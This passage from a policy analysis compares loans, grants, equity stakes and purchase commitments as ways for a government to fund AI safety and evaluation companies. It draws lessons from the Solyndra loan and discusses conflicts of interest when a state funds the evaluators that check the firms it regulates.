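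The assumed default rate of four in ten may be too low. Most of the early Energy Department borrowers without long-term sales contracts defaulted. More than half of venture-backed start-ups end at a loss, though a company can lose money for its shareholders and still repay a loan. The assumed 10% recovery is not especially pessimistic either, since the government recovered even less from Solyndra.

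A government could decide not to charge the extra and accept the $36 million loss for the sake of the public benefit. For the same expected cost, it could give away $36 million in grants. The loans would fund $100 million of work, because the successful companies would repay their share. But the government would know the cost of grants from the start, while the loans would cost $72 million if eight borrowers defaulted instead of four. The surviving borrowers would also have spent their first years saving for repayments.

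Loans make more sense for a few kinds of company. An evaluator buying its own servers could offer them as collateral, although computing equipment loses value quickly. An AI security company with signed contracts could borrow against its future income, but private lenders may already be willing to lend to it, in which case a government loan would add little.

### Comparing the alternatives

The choice of instrument affects who loses money when a project fails and how the failure looks to voters.

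| Instrument | Who bears the loss if the work fails | Who judges quality | What a public failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan or guarantee | Shareholders first, then the government | Credit staff and their advisers | A bankruptcy with a large unpaid debt |
| Grant | The government | Expert reviewers | Research that nobody uses |
| Shares | The government and the other investors | Investment staff and the other investors | A worthless stake, or a sale that takes a key tester out of independent hands |
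| Purchase contract | The company until it delivers, then the government | The department that uses the product | An expensive tool that misses a serious attack |
| Promise to buy anything that meets a standard | Companies and their investors | Whoever writes and runs the test | A product that passes the test but fails in use |

Grants suit research that has no buyer yet, such as a new way of reading a model's internals. They can also help a company raise money from private investors, as early grants did in clean energy, but they don't necessarily help it get acquired or go public.

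Some grants require companies to find matching money. Sovereign AI's grants for datasets and similar assets normally cover up to half of a project's costs, and companies on the commercial track must raise the rest privately, according to DSIT's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* (2026). Matching shows the government whether private investors will also back a project, as it did with Tesla. But a test that mainly protects the public may attract no private money, so matching favours projects that would earn a profit. The scheme partly allows for this by paying up to 70% of costs when a project has wide benefits and would not otherwise go ahead.

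Buying shares suits a company with a chance of very large sales, as Goodfire may have. The taxpayer then gains if the company succeeds, which would answer part of Warren's objection. Warrants added to a loan can do the same if they remain valid after early repayment, which Tesla's did not. But a public fund that invests on market terms faces the same pressures as a private one and will tend to choose the same companies. Sovereign AI's most useful contribution may be computing time, because it offers each start-up as much as one million processor hours, which would be worth £2 million at an assumed price of £2 an hour.

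A government could also protect an evaluator's independence by owning shares in it. OpenAI could buy Promptfoo because Promptfoo's investors agreed to sell. A government with a small stake could insist on a right to block a sale to an AI developer, though private investors would then pay less for their own shares.

Purchase contracts directly address the shortage of customers. They suit AI security companies and evaluators, because government departments use AI and need to know whether it is safe. Companies in the Sovereign AI programme keep the intellectual property they create, so they can sell the same product to others. A signed contract also makes it easier for a company to borrow, as it did for Fervo.

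Public purchasing is limited by what each department needs for itself. A department will probably pay to protect its own chatbot before it pays to test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. The AI Security Institute is better placed to buy such tests, and could spend part of its extra £120 million on outside evaluators.

A promise to buy leaves even more of the risk with companies. Suppose a government promises £30 million for the first tool that catches 95% of deceptive answers from models the tool's developers have never seen, with few false alarms. If nobody succeeds, the government pays nothing. A company that thinks it has a 25% chance of winning should value the promise at £7.5 million, so an attempt costing £6 million is worth making. Investors must also believe that the government will still pay several years later, even after one or two elections.

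A government's promise to buy AI safety products is only as useful as the test used to judge them. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government acknowledged that the quality of existing assurance products was unclear and that technical standards were still developing. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The government considered certifying assurance methods or accrediting firms, but decided the market was too young and began by working towards qualifications for individual staff.

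Slow certification is another problem. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying cybersecurity products, takes six months to a year on average. By the time an AI tool passed such a process, developers might have replaced the models it was tested on. For now, grants and small purchases are safer than a large commitment because reviewers can change their requirements as they learn.

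### Lessons from Solyndra for a public fund

The failures in the Solyndra loan suggest five rules for any public fund that supports AI safety companies. The rules are inferences from one loan and the portfolio around it, and nobody has tested them on AI companies.

The fund should check sales claims with customers, because Solyndra's advisers relied too much on what the company told them about its contracts. Staff should ask each customer how much it must buy, at what price and whether it can cancel. If a company reports £5 million of contracts and £4 million of that comes from trials that customers can abandon, the fund should count only £1 million. The fund should repeat the check before each large payment, because the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that Solyndra gave inaccurate information both when it applied for the loan and while drawing it down.

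Payments should depend on milestones that test the main doubts about the company. The Energy Department paid Solyndra as construction progressed, but that progress couldn't show whether anyone would pay enough for the panels. For an interpretability company, a better milestone would be an outside team repeating its results on a new model, or a customer renewing at full price.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on their milestones. That limits losses, but it would be hard on a start-up with no savings. A company that spends £150,000 a month on wages must find that amount before the first payment arrives. A small advance, which the institute allows in exceptional cases, would solve this at little risk.

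The Energy Department kept paying Solyndra long after the company's auditors issued a warning. Officials should decide when payments will stop before they make the first one, while they have no failure to hide. For example, payments could stop automatically if a company misses two milestones in a row, or has less than three months of cash and cannot attract a new investor. Research often runs late for good reasons, so someone outside the team that approved the money should be able to override the rule, and should publish the reasons for doing so.

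The fund should also publish how much it expects to lose. US law already requires such an estimate for loans, and if the expected cost later falls, the savings go back to the Treasury, according to GAO. A grant programme could publish the share of projects it expects to fail. If voters have heard that four companies in ten will probably fail, they have less reason to treat the first failure as a scandal. The estimate should cover the whole fund rather than each company, since customers might abandon a company that the government had publicly called likely to fail.

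Finally, the government should support many companies and avoid promoting one as a symbol of success. If it backs a single company with a 40% chance of failure, the whole programme has a 40% chance of looking like a failure. If it backs ten such companies and their failures are independent, the chance that seven or more fail is about 5%. But the failures of AI safety companies are partly related. Several evaluators might fail together if a law requiring assessments never passed, so the fund should include companies with different kinds of customers.

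These rules would slow the fund down and add to its costs. A £200,000 grant does not justify the checks that a £10 million investment needs. Too many checks could also make officials refuse every risky project, which many supporters of public lending believe happened in the US after 2011.

### When the government pays the companies that check its regulated firms

A public fund for AI safety has a conflict of interest that was mostly absent from the energy loans. The government may finance an evaluator, require developers to use evaluators, and then rely on that evaluator's reports to decide whether a developer has broken the rules.

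If a regulator owns 10% of an evaluator, making assessments compulsory will raise the value of its own shares, and admitting that the evaluator missed a dangerous fault will lower it. Grants and purchases create a weaker version of this conflict of interest. An evaluator that gets 40% of its income from one agency will hesitate to contradict that agency, whether the agency wants a harsh report on a foreign developer or a lenient one on a domestic company.

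The UK is moving towards this position. The AI Security Institute tests models, gives grants and will help shape technical standards, though it is not a regulator. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Two months later Narayan announced the first Sovereign AI contracts. The same minister therefore speaks for the state as investor, customer, tester and possible lawmaker.

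AI developers also contribute to government programmes. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's first round. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered up to £200 million of credits for using their models to a new government laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. A minister who wants to keep that help may be reluctant to confront either company, even if nobody mentions the connection.

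Refusing to fund evaluators would avoid the conflict but leave them dependent on donors and developers. Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. A new AI regulator might be just as short of staff and would need outside help.

Separating the roles is a better answer. The body that invests in or gives grants to AI safety companies should have no part in writing or enforcing the rules, and should not own shares in a company that does compulsory assessments. The regulator could assign and pay evaluators, as Gujarat's regulator did with pollution auditors. A third body, such as the Centre for AI Measurement, could do the rechecks, provided it had not helped develop the tests it was checking.
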